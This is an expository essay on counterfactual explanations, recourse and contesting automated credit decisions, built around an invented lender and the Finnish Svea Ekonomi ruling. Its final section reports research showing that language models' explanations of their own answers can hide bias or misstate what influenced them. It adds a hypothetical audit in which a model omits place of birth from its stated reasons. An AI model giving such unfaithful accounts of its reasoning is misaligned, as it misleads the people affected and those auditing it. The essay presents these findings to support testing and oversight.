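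Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures using a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They searched for inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a plain squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, although American averages normally stop at about 4. The weighted distance kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

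For two Black students, the counterfactual explanation was that a neural network would have changed its prediction if they had scored higher on an exam and been white. The students cannot change their race, but the explanation is good evidence that the prediction depended on it. A counterfactual that doesn't involve changing race is not evidence that race had no effect, because the same network produced such counterfactuals for white students.

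Similarly, the lender's software can't determine whether the applicant really missed the payment. If she did, she can't undo it, and the counterfactual about it is useless as advice. If the record is false, that counterfactual is the only one of the three she needs.

A true counterfactual can also omit the factor that counted most. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactuals with the principal reasons that American lenders have to give. Principal reasons should identify what weighed most heavily against an applicant, whereas a counterfactual describes what would have been enough for approval. If the lender writes only that an income of 4,000 euros a month would have been enough, the applicant doesn't learn that a missed payment lowered her score by 40 points, and she has no reason to check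 the record.

### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable inputs, meaning those that a person can influence. They restrict the search accordingly:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a list of changes to the applicant's file x, and A(x) contains only the changes open to her. Her age can't fall, for example, and she can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The cost measures how hard the changes are. For linear models, which add up weighted features as the invented lender does, the software either finds the easiest set of changes that would get her approved or proves that none exists. It can repeat the search to produce what Ustun and colleagues call a flipset, a list of alternative ways to get approval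 that a lender could include in a refusal notice.

The proof that no change would work is useful because even a readable model can leave people without recourse. Suppose the invented lender capped the points for income at 50 and for time in the job at 40. An applicant with one missed payment could then score at most 50. If the missed payment stayed on her record permanently, the lender would always refuse her, however much she earned.

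Ustun and colleagues found this problem when they audited models trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers. Changing the limit on how many features a model could use hardly affected its accuracy, but as the model dropped features that people could change, more people lost any route to approval. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording recent defaults instead, so that an old one eventually stops counting.

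Recourse can also exist but be too difficult to achieve. In another audit, Ustun and colleagues measured this difficulty by how many percentiles a person would have to move in at least one feature. They trained one model on data from 112,500 people and another on the same data without anyone under 35, because young adults are often missing from credit records. Both models approved 10% of people. For refused young adults, the median required change was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. In a third audit, the difficulty of recourse differed between men and women although the model didn't use gender.

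The results of these audits depend on which features the researchers treated as changeable. In the audit of young adults, they fixed only age and number of dependents. The flipset for a typical 28-year-old included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. That change might flip the model's prediction, which was based on correlations among past borrowers, but no lender would want to recommend paying late.

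### Actions and their side effects

An applicant can't simply edit her income. She has to ask for a raise, work more hours or find another job, and each of these may change other entries in her file. Barocas and colleagues use the example of a loan that depends on income and length of employment. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her time in the job starts again from zero. For the invented lender, the results would be:

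| What happens | Monthly income | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises and nothing else changes | 4,000 euros | 2 | 60 |
| She takes a new job at 4,000 euros | 4,000 euros | 0 | 40 |
| She takes a new job at 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 0 | 60 |
| She stays three more years and gets a raise of 100 euros | 2,500 euros | 5 | 60 |

A notice that says "you would have got the loan with 4,000 euros a month" is true, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn that much will receive another refusal.

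Side effects can help as well. Karimi and colleagues imagine someone who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000, and he has only $200,000. The counterfactuals tell him to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of only $10,000 is enough. The calculation has three steps:

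1. Work out what the file implies about him. Thirty per cent of his salary is $22,500, so he has $2,500 in savings from other sources.
2. Make the change by setting his salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. His savings become $25,500 plus $2,500, or $28,000, and 85,000 plus five times 28,000 is 225,000.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest action that would change the model's decision, instead of the nearest profile that would. They tried this on German credit data, where the model rated a 32-year-old man as risky. The nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Their method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period.

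This approach also allows for features that a person can't change directly but that change when something else does. A higher salary, for example, may affect a credit score. The approach doesn't yet fully cover the job example, because a new job changes income and length of employment at the same time, and Karimi and colleagues leave such actions to later work.

Recourse advice can be no more reliable than the causal model behind it. A lender would need to know how income affects a particular applicant's savings, not just borrowers' savings on average. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) warns that more demanding causal questions require stronger assumptions, many of which can't be tested directly.

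Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, which they considered hard to build, hard to explain to lay people, and unnecessary for someone who only wants to check a file for errors. The job example shows when leaving them out is right. If the lender deletes a false missed payment, the applicant's income and time in the job stay the same, so the counterfactual holds exactly. It is safe to assume that nothing else changes when a record is corrected, but this is usually a poor assumption when a person changes their circumstances.

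### Effort and time

Finding the easiest change requires a measure of how hard each change is, and the person who must make the change may disagree with that measure. By default, Ustun and colleagues treat moving up ten percentiles as equally hard for every feature, though experts can adjust this. A parent who can't work longer hours may find it easy to stay in the same job but impossible to earn more, while a person on a temporary contract may find it easy to earn more but impossible to stay in the same job.

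To take such differences into account, a lender would have to learn much more about its applicants. Barocas and colleagues see a conflict here, since the lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their autonomy. Beretta's interactive tool, the Feature Space Navigator, instead lets people judge the effort for themselves. Users change the features directly and see what happens to the decision, without anyone having defined in advance which changes are reasonable. The evaluation consists of worked examples on standard datasets, so it doesn't show whether lay people would find good options this way. Someone who doesn't realise that a new job resets her years could be misled by the tool as easily as by a notice.

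How hard a recommendation is to follow also depends on how long it takes. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for six more months. If the raise would take six months of exhausting work, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, waiting is the wrong advice. Beretta adds that ignoring time in recommendations can worsen inequality for disadvantaged groups.

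### When the lender retrains its model

The longer the advice takes to follow, the more likely the lender is to have changed its model by the time the applicant returns. The advice can itself contribute to this change. König, Fokkema and colleagues point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) that if many people follow such advice, the data change, and a model refitted to the new data may have a different boundary between approval and refusal. Applicants who followed the advice may then be refused again.

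Suppose the invented lender advises hundreds of applicants to stay in their jobs for six years. Time in a job used to predict repayment because reliable people tended to stay. Now many people stay only to qualify, and they repay no better than before. The lender retrains its model, and each year in the job now earns 7 points instead of 10. The applicant returns after four years with the same income and the same missed payment. She would have scored 68 under the old rule, but under the new one she scores 48 + 42 − 40 = 50.

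König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the updated model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted for following it, no matter how much new data the lender collects. The lender can't easily promise to meet this standard when it sends the notice.

Advice is more likely to remain valid after a lender retrains its model if following it makes people more likely to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe successful recourse as a change in both the decision and the facts, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. Paying off another debt may well achieve both, while staying in an unsuitable job to collect points may only get the loan approved. A lender could also promise to apply its old model to anyone who follows its advice within a fixed period. It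 would then bear the risk of lending to some people whom its new model would refuse, which gives it a reason to advise carefully.

### Why recourse matters

Huang and Grote summarise two philosophical arguments for recourse. In one, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that people need recourse to plan their lives. A loan may be a step towards a home or a business, and a person can pursue such goals over several years only if the institutions she depends on behave regularly and understandably, and if she can correct a setback. This ability to plan is close to what Vredenburgh calls agency. It makes retraining a model a moral problem as well as a technical one, because an applicant who has arranged four years of her life around a rule loses something if the lender replaces it without warning.

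Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien start from the capability approach, which judges people's situation by the real options they have to live in ways they value. On this view, a recommendation is useful only if the person can carry it out. The applicant could correctly be told that doubling her income would change the decision, but this would not give her a real option. Recommendations should also differ enough in difficulty and timing to suit different people.

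Ustun and colleagues argue that models should provide recourse wherever people ought to have some control over decisions about them, as in lending, hiring and social services. They extend this to predictions of reoffending. A defendant should be able to escape a high-risk label by, for example, clearing his criminal record. Otherwise, the model may give him that label because of his age alone.

Giving everyone recourse may make a lender's model less accurate, since a past default might predict repayment well however old it is. Ustun and colleagues accept that unchangeable features can improve predictions or make a model harder to manipulate, but in their audit of credit card customers, some models that gave everyone recourse were almost as accurate as the best one. A lender needs to make the same comparison to know how much accuracy it would lose.

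### Advice from the party that refused

Recourse is based on the assumption that the refusal was correct. Whether counterfactuals can provide grounds for overturning a refusal is a separate question. If a lender refuses a loan because its record of the applicant's employment is wrong, advice to stay in the job for four more years makes the applicant responsible for making up for the lender's mistake. If the record is correct but the lender's rule is unfair, the same advice leaves the applicant to satisfy the rule and does nothing to change it.

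A lender that chooses which few changes to suggest also steers the applicant. It is deciding what would be good for her, which Barocas and colleagues call paternalism in the name of autonomy, but it knows only what is in her loan application. If she turns down a better job because the lender advised her to stay in her current one, she may get the loan and be worse off overall.

A lender also doesn't have to consider the applicant's interests when choosing which explanation to give her. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that the preference for feasible, actionable explanations makes explanation hacking possible, where the provider picks the explanation that suits it. The term recalls p-hacking, where a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one with a publishable result. Sullivan had earlier helped make the capability argument for recourse.

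The hypothetical lender has an incentive to mention the applicant's time in her job rather than the missed payment. She may dispute the record of a missed payment, and an employee would then have to investigate, but if she is told about her time in the job, she will probably not return for four years. Both statements are true, so either would pass a test of faithfulness.

Choosing which explanation to show could also be profitable. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes a platform that combines explanations with targeted advertising, an idea its subtitle calls a double-edged sword. Advertising might pay for explanations that companies would otherwise not provide. But if a training provider pays for advertisements next to advice about income, the platform earns more by telling people to increase their income than by telling them to check their records.

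Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which leaves less room for this kind of selection. But Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender that gives out enough counterfactuals eventually reveals its model, so lenders that want to protect their models will resist.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would prefer explanations to aim at understanding. The invented lender could do this by sending the point rules, which would let the applicant work out every counterfactual herself, including those the lender would prefer not to mention. A lender with an opaque model has no such rules to send, but it could still choose its distance measure and its list of changeable features before receiving any applications, and publish both. An auditor could then check whether the counterfactual in a notice was the one the published method selects.

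## Grounds for contesting a decision

An applicant who was refused a loan by mistake needs information that gives the lender a reason to review or reverse the decision. Advice on how to qualify next time doesn't help her. Researchers disagree about how much contestability should cover, and about whether counterfactuals and factor weights give her any grounds for contesting the decision.

### A narrow and a broad definition

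For Huang and Grote, a decision is contestable if the person it affects gets information she can use to demand a reversal, a review, a correction or a fresh run of the procedure. The information doesn't have to describe the model's inner logic. For example, a lender could tell an applicant how uncertain its model was about her, which isn't an explanation but may help her case. Huang and Grote assume the decision is fully automated, because a loan officer who misuses a good score or makes up for a bad one makes it harder to tell what went wrong.

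*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2023) defines contestability much more broadly, as protecting people from fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by making human intervention possible, as part of a procedure that connects decision subjects with the people who control the system. This definition would cover an applicant who argues that no lender should score missed payments at all. Huang and Grote would call that a demand for justification, because it concerns the use of the model for everyone. They separate justification from contestation because the two require different information; test results for thousands of borrowers, for example, won't help one applicant find an error in her file.

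The narrow definition is more useful to someone drafting a refusal notice, but it leaves out who has to respond to the applicant. Even good evidence does not help an applicant who gets no response.

Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, a lower standard than overturning a decision requires. How strong the evidence must be for each depends on the law or practice in question. If the loan applicant says she never had an account with the company that reported her missed payment, the lender has reason to check. A letter from that company confirming that somebody else was the debtor should settle the matter. A lender that insisted on the letter before checking anything would make her do the investigating herself.

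### When a decision is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should overturn a decision, judging decisions by the lender's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. A decision is *normatively correct* if it fits this aim in the individual case, so that d* = y, where y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise.

The lender can't observe y in advance, so it sets a threshold τ for the probability of repayment. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true probability for people with her features, x:

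approve if p(x) > τ

The lender doesn't know this probability either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the data in its files, x̃, which may be wrong. What it actually does is:

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Suppose the invented lender's 60 points correspond to a 90% chance of repayment. If 100 applicants each have an 85% chance, the lender refuses them all, although 85 of them would have repaid. All 100 refusals are epistemically correct and 85 are normatively incorrect. Nobody can tell at the time which 85 applicants would have repaid, so an applicant's insistence that she is one of them is a weak ground for contesting the refusal.

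Freiesleben and colleagues start from the lender's standards because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation a lender will find it hard to reject an argument based on principles it already accepts. They don't claim that the lender's aim or threshold is morally right.

From these definitions they derive four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

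| Level | What it means for a refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features put her above the threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gets the decision wrong for some file close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some file close to hers, whether or not the decision is wrong |

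Epistemic contestability implies the two levels below it only if the applicant's file is accurate. If the model has no faults but her file contains another person's missed payment, the decision to refuse her is epistemically incorrect, even though the model makes no mistakes on cases like hers. Searching the model for faults would not reveal this error.

### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

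An explanation can reveal a mistake in a model without giving the applicant grounds to contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved one of 1,382. This looks absurd, and the model has made a mistake, but the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the applicant has no claim to the smaller one either.

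People judge explanations by rules of thumb, and Freiesleben and colleagues pair three of these rules with an explanation method that can expose a clash:

- Continuity: two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual can show that they don't.
- Monotonicity: a higher income, say, should never hurt. LIME may give income a negative weight.
- Sufficient reasons: certain facts should be enough for approval. Anchors, a method that looks for facts that almost always produce the same decision in similar cases, may show that the model treats some of the same people's circumstances as enough for refusal.

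These rules have exceptions. A lender can rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a clash with a rule proves little even when the rule is correct. In their example, a single feature x, between 0 and 1, equals the true chance of repayment, and the approval threshold is 0.5. A faulty model estimates this chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

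| Person | Clash | Where the model goes wrong | Decision about this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2, refused | Somebody just above 0.25 gets the loan | It should refuse that person too | Correct |
| x = 0.6, approved | LIME finds that a higher x lowers the estimate, though the true chance rises | The estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.6 | Correct |
| x = 0.55, approved | Anchors finds that 0.25 to 0.75 is enough for approval, though people below 0.5 should be refused | It approves people such as one at 0.49 | Correct |

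The third case is less convincing than the other two, because the rule about people below 0.5 doesn't cover somebody at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover the applicant and called for approval, it would prove that refusing her was wrong, and she wouldn't need Anchors to show this. But a rule without exceptions is hard to find. Even a rule that approves anyone with a high salary has exceptions, since heavy debts can outweigh the salary.

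A clash can still give an auditor good reason to examine the whole model. The tree behind the 1,344-mark refusal was right 68% of the time, on data in which 70% of people were good risks, so approving everybody would have been right slightly more often. Freiesleben and colleagues built it as an example of a model that fits its training data too closely. The clash might even meet Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review, although most models make errors somewhere and a lender could reply that this error is harmless.

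### Errors in the file

Incorrect data are the simplest of the three stronger kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe. Suppose the missed payment belonged to another person with the same name. Without it, the applicant's score rises from 28 to 68, and she qualifies. If the lender accepts the correction, it can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. The applicant has to prove what the true data are, and the correction must change the outcome. If the only error were that the lender had recorded two years in her job instead of three, her corrected score would be 38, and the refusal would stand.

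People often can't see errors in the data a lender uses, because the lender adds information from its own databases and from public records to what they enter themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to tell applicants which data they used. They also want applicants to have what-if access, which would let them enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's output for each.

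Huang and Grote consider a similar case in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank might have got the ratio wrong because of a clerical error, outdated records or a wrong formula. If it told her that a ratio below a certain figure would have got her the mortgage, she could work out that her actual ratio was already below it. But the bank could equally send her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote think it would be easier and more reliable to show her the record, ask her to confirm it and run the application again if it is wrong.

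They say this guarantees finding any input error, which is optimistic because people overlook things. A correct record also doesn't rule out a wrong formula. To catch that, Aisha would have to see the ratio the bank calculated as well as the debts and income behind it. Similarly, if the invented lender's software had mistakenly deducted 50 points for the missed payment, the applicant could find the error only by comparing her points with the published rule.

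### Disagreement among equally good models

Developers could usually have ended up with a different model. They choose a type of model, decide how strongly to discourage complexity, and set a random seed, the number that starts off the random steps in training. Other reasonable choices produce models that are about as accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that the lender draw a random sample of such models, run the applicant's file through each of them and report the smaller of two shares:

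estimate = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

Suppose the hypothetical lender draws ten models that are as accurate as its own, and four would approve the applicant while six would refuse her. If approving her is epistemically correct, six of the models are wrong about her, and if refusing her is correct, four are. A model drawn at random from this sample therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, so the estimate is 0.4, the smaller of the two shares.

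Her refusal was wrong only if she should have been approved, and counting models can't show how likely that is, so the 40% should not be read as the chance that the refusal was wrong. The estimate also ignores whether most of the models would approve or refuse her. If nine of the ten would approve her and the lender happens to use the tenth, the estimate falls to 10%, although her case for contesting the refusal is much stronger than before. A notice should therefore give the share of models that would approve her.

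The result also depends on how the lender samples the rival models. Many researchers count any model of similar accuracy as a rival. Freiesleben and colleagues count only models that come from the same selection process, with the developers' choices drawn at random and without regard to the applicant's data. This stops a lender from picking models because they refuse her, but the lender still specifies the process. If the lender varies only the random seed, all ten models may be nearly identical and refuse her, giving an estimate of 0. If the lender allows many types of model and a looser accuracy standard, the models will probably disagree more. The lender would have to fix the list of permitted choices before anyone applied, and an auditor would need to see it.

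Small samples also make the estimate too low on average. Suppose half of all possible models would approve her. Two models drawn at random agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and otherwise the estimate is 0.5. The average is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.5. An estimate from ten models is better but still imprecise. A sample of ten would contain exactly four approvals about one time in ten whether the true share of approving models was 20% or 60%.

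The calculation also assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. A lender with years of repayment records for that model might have such a reason.

Freiesleben and colleagues think multiplicity can justify reversing a decision. A figure of 0.4 looks more like grounds for a review, since six of the ten models support the refusal. Reviewers should check how far apart the models' estimates are. If they all lie between 88% and 92%, the applicant is close to the 90% threshold, and some disagreement is unavoidable. If they range from 50% to 98%, the models have learned little about people like her, and more information about her could settle the question.

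### Evidence the model never used

Now suppose the applicant did miss the payment, her file is correct and all ten models refuse her. She has enough savings to cover the loan, but savings aren't among the lender's three features, so no query to the model can take them into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*, meaning facts that would change the decision if the lender considered them together with the features it already uses. They compare it to the handwritten notes and earlier drafts that a student accused of cheating shows the professor.

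Huang and Grote's example of a model that fails to generalise has the same structure. A hospital's model with 95% accuracy predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would be lower if he weren't vegan. This is reasonable for most people, because vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that he is probably among the 5% the model gets wrong.

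As Huang and Grote admit, this argument also requires him to know a lot, because he has to connect diet, iron, anaemia and fatigue with his own diagnosis. Even then, the argument may fail. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction could be right for a different reason. Showing that a model's usual reasoning doesn't apply to a person isn't enough to show that its prediction is wrong.

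Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of extra evidence by appealing to the principle that beliefs should rest on all available evidence. They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. For example, if 100 applicants each have a 92% chance of repaying and the threshold is 90%, the lender approves them all, and 8 are expected to default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 84% chance. The lender refuses the second group, 42 of whom would be expected to repay, so the expected number of mistakes rises from 8 to 42.

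The lender is still better off. A 90% threshold makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good borrower, and at that ratio the cost of the lender's mistakes falls from 72 to 42. There is therefore still a case for considering all the evidence, but the benefit goes to the lender and leaves some applicants worse off.

This is harder to put into practice because the lender has no model that includes savings. Somebody has to judge how much they should count, and the applicant has to explain why they should change the result. She will send only evidence in her favour. Freiesleben and colleagues expect such cases to end in negotiation, and think lenders have most reason to listen when their model is inaccurate or uncertain about the applicant.

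### Discrimination and the Finnish case

The applicant has so far accepted the lender's aims and argued that it misjudged her. A lender can also break the law while following its own standards perfectly, as in the Finnish refusal that depended on sex and mother tongue. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how, in July 2015, the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area who wanted to buy building materials online. When he asked for a justification, the company first replied that it didn't have to give one, and then that the decision was based on a statistical rating from a scoring service.

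The man had no payment defaults on record, and the company hadn't looked at his income. The system scored him on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, giving fewer points to groups in which poor credit records were more common. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal prohibited the practice in decision 216/2017. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, dates the decision to 21 March 2018. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine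 of 100,000 euros.

According to FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, the tribunal held that lenders may never use a customer's sex in a credit decision. It considered the use of native language particularly reprehensible, and thought that using age might be acceptable mainly for young people. AlgorithmWatch reports that the tribunal thought where the man lived was no indication of his ability to pay. The company's country manager objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria. The company said it would appeal but never did.

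The three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe don't quite fit this case. The data about the man were correct, and men did default more often, so the score may have been accurate for the group. His income might have counted as overruling evidence, but the ruling concerned which criteria a lender may use. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so their conclusion that explanations can't justify a reversal applies to errors of prediction. In this case, two counterfactuals summed up what was wrong with the decision, although the man had to go through the ombudsman because the company's replies explained so little.

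Under Huang and Grote's general rule, a counterfactual is a ground for contesting a decision if it changes a feature that the law or the institution's own rules exclude from consideration, and the decision depends on that feature robustly enough to trigger a review. The counterfactual needn't describe the smallest possible change or the main reason for the refusal. In their example, an employer tells Kenji that he would have got the job with one more year of experience. If he would also have got it had he been white, he can contest the decision on that basis.

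Software that generates recourse advice leaves out counterfactuals that change a person's race or sex, because people can't make those changes. A lender would have to search for them separately, and checking one feature at a time can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rejects a woman who isn't white and would still reject her if she were a white woman or a man who isn't white, but would accept her if she were a white man. The number of checks grows quickly with the number of features. If each feature has two values, two features require three checks and five require 31.

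Even the right counterfactual may be only part of a case. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, also had to connect his result with his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, which another applicant with the same result might lack. Models can also discriminate through stand-ins, such as postcodes in segregated cities, and changing only the applicant's race in the file wouldn't reveal that.

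Applicants in Finland still can't assume that their lender has done these checks. The ombudsman, quoted by Equinet, said at the time of the ruling that the company's procedure was not exceptional. Eight years later, FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) reported that some lenders had not assessed whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law.

### Letting applicants query the model

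Lenders that choose which counterfactual to send can avoid the ones that would cause them trouble. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting decision subjects put a limited number of their own questions to the model. An applicant knows things about herself that the lender doesn't, so she can use these questions to test her suspicions. Freiesleben and colleagues' what-if access is much the same idea.

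In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who could change an applicant's details and see the result learned more than people who browsed fixed examples. But they could try as often as they liked, whereas an applicant with only a few queries has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who can't think which of her habits might have caused it. She could start with her most plausible suspicion, or spread her queries across different kinds of facts. Huang and Grote suggest giving her a short summary of the features that usually matter most, and access to a caseworker who knows the model and earlier disputes.

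The limit on queries is meant to protect privacy and secrecy, because someone who asks enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. A simple model can be reconstructed from very few queries. The applicant in the example already knows her score of 28. If the lender returns scores, she can ask about 100 euros more income, one more year in her job and no missed payment. From the answers of 30, 38 and 68, she can work out every weight in the rule. If the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", she learns almost nothing about the weights, but she does learn that she would qualify without the missed payment, which would be enough to contest a false record.

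Limiting each person's queries doesn't limit the total, however. If 1,000 applicants make five queries each and share the results, they have 5,000 answers between them. A lender that needs to keep its model secret would have to consider what all its answers reveal together. EU law doesn't allow it to refuse to answer simply by calling the model a trade secret.

Gaming is a separate concern. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are better placed to adjust their details to suit a model, which may worsen inequality over time. The risk depends on the query. An applicant who learns that she would qualify without the missed payment can't exploit this unless she can prove that the record is false. If she learns that a slightly different loan period or stated purpose would get her approved, she can change the form. A lender could therefore freely allow queries about disputed records and protected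 characteristics, and be more careful with features that are easy to change. It would also have to let applicants raise other suspicions, or it would again be choosing which of its mistakes they can find.

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR already gives people much of what they need. They read the right to express one's point of view as covering new evidence, and the right to an explanation as possibly including what-if access and a figure for multiplicity. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment gives the second reading some support, because the Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. But the Court didn't say that she could choose the data herself, and it didn't mention rival models. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training several models and answering everyone who sends in evidence could be expensive, but they question whether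 a lender that can't support people who contest its decisions should automate those decisions.

### What people want when they contest a decision

These proposals mostly concern one person and one model, but the 21 people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed about Amsterdam's system for detecting illegal holiday letting wanted more. The interviewers asked these people, whose knowledge of AI varied, what they would contest, how they would do it and what information they would need.

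Yurrita and colleagues sort participants' answers into three groups. Participants wanted help making sense of the decision, and were willing to talk to officials and outsiders to get it. They wanted support in contesting it, both from the city and from others in the same position. They also wanted to know who was responsible, which meant seeing how people inside the administration had contributed to the decision. An applicant who enters queries into a web page on their own gets some help making sense of the decision, but no support in contesting it and no information about who was responsible.

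Judging by the interviews, the broad definition better describes what people want. Earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues cite support this, finding that some people want to contest a system's goals or the use of automation itself. The narrow definition is still valid, because an applicant with a false record needs to find it. Contact with others in the same position could help with that too. An applicant who loses points for a payment she didn't actually miss will suspect a clerical error, but if twenty such applicants compare their letters, they may discover that the same company reported them all.

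The participants were answering questions about a hypothetical case, and the interviewers had already told them that they could object. The Dutch data protection authority's survey on the right to human intervention showed that many people don't know they can. These people won't query or appeal a decision unless somebody tells them it's possible. A lender can have every applicant check her record, however, by showing her the income, years in the job and missed payments it has recorded and asking whether they are right before it calculates a score.

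## Language models and research on model internals

A lender whose model uses only three features can ask an applicant to check those three entries. A large language model, a neural network that generates text one word or part of a word at a time, can take in a whole application, including letters and bank statements, without anyone listing beforehand what should count. In the notice for the CPDP conference workshop *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the Dutch data protection authority observes that organisations are building these models into more and more workplace software.

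A language model can affect a decision without making it. A law firm's article on Mondaq notes that language models are taking on intermediate steps in processes where an older model or a set of rules still makes the final decision. For example, the invented lender might keep its points system but use a language model to count the missed payments on bank statements. The arithmetic would be as easy to read as before, but the applicant would also need to see which lines on the statements the model had counted as missed payments.

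A refusal is harder to explain when the language model itself recommends it. The lender could prompt the model for an explanation, read the text it generates before its answer, or rely on researchers who examine the model's internal computation.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Users can easily ask a language model why it gave an answer, and they usually get a fluent reply. The Dutch authority refuses to accept such replies as explanations, and PPC Land reports the example behind its refusal. In it, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. This is true of the answer, but the model can't evaluate its own training or its parameters, the numbers that training sets, so its reply doesn't show how they produced the answer.

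*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), apparently the paper the authority cites, compares language models' explanations of their own answers with LIME and SHAP. Those methods can mislead, but they derive their weights from the model's behaviour. When someone asks a language model for its reasons, it generates more text the same way it generated the answer. The paper calls such text an "exoplanation". It also mentions one study in which the factor weights a model gave for its own answers performed about as well as LIME's, so a self-explanation can be accurate, but the reader can't tell when it is.

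Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) alter a concept in the question and check the effect on the answer. They then compare the concepts that influenced the answer with those the explanation implies were influential. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

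The hypothetical lender could run a similar test if it replaced its points system with a language model. Suppose the model recommends refusing the applicant and, when asked why, cites one missed payment and a short time in the job. An auditor changes one entry in the file at a time and runs each version 100 times, because the model's output can vary between runs.

| Version of the file | Recommendations to refuse, out of 100 |
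|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| No missed payment | 88 |
| Six years in the job | 60 |
| Different place of birth | 45 |

Time in the job did matter, but the missed payment made almost no difference. Place of birth mattered most, and the explanation left it out. An applicant who believed this explanation would try to get the payment record corrected and never learn that she might have a discrimination claim.

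The square-root example also shows that self-explanations can give people claims to check. Anyone who doubts the answer can multiply 3 by 3. Similarly, if the model's reply mentions an unpaid instalment in March, the applicant can look at her March statement, whether or not that instalment affected the recommendation. But she can't check the refusal as a whole this way, because no calculation will prove that she would have repaid.

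The authority's doubts extend to opaque models in general. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes from the draft that organisations using large neural networks for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their GDPR duties. According to the article on Mondaq, this is one of the strictest positions to date, but the law generally doesn't require perfect explainability or a reconstruction of every computational step. A business can still explain which data, policies and model version it used, how it controlled and validated the model, and when a human can review a decision.

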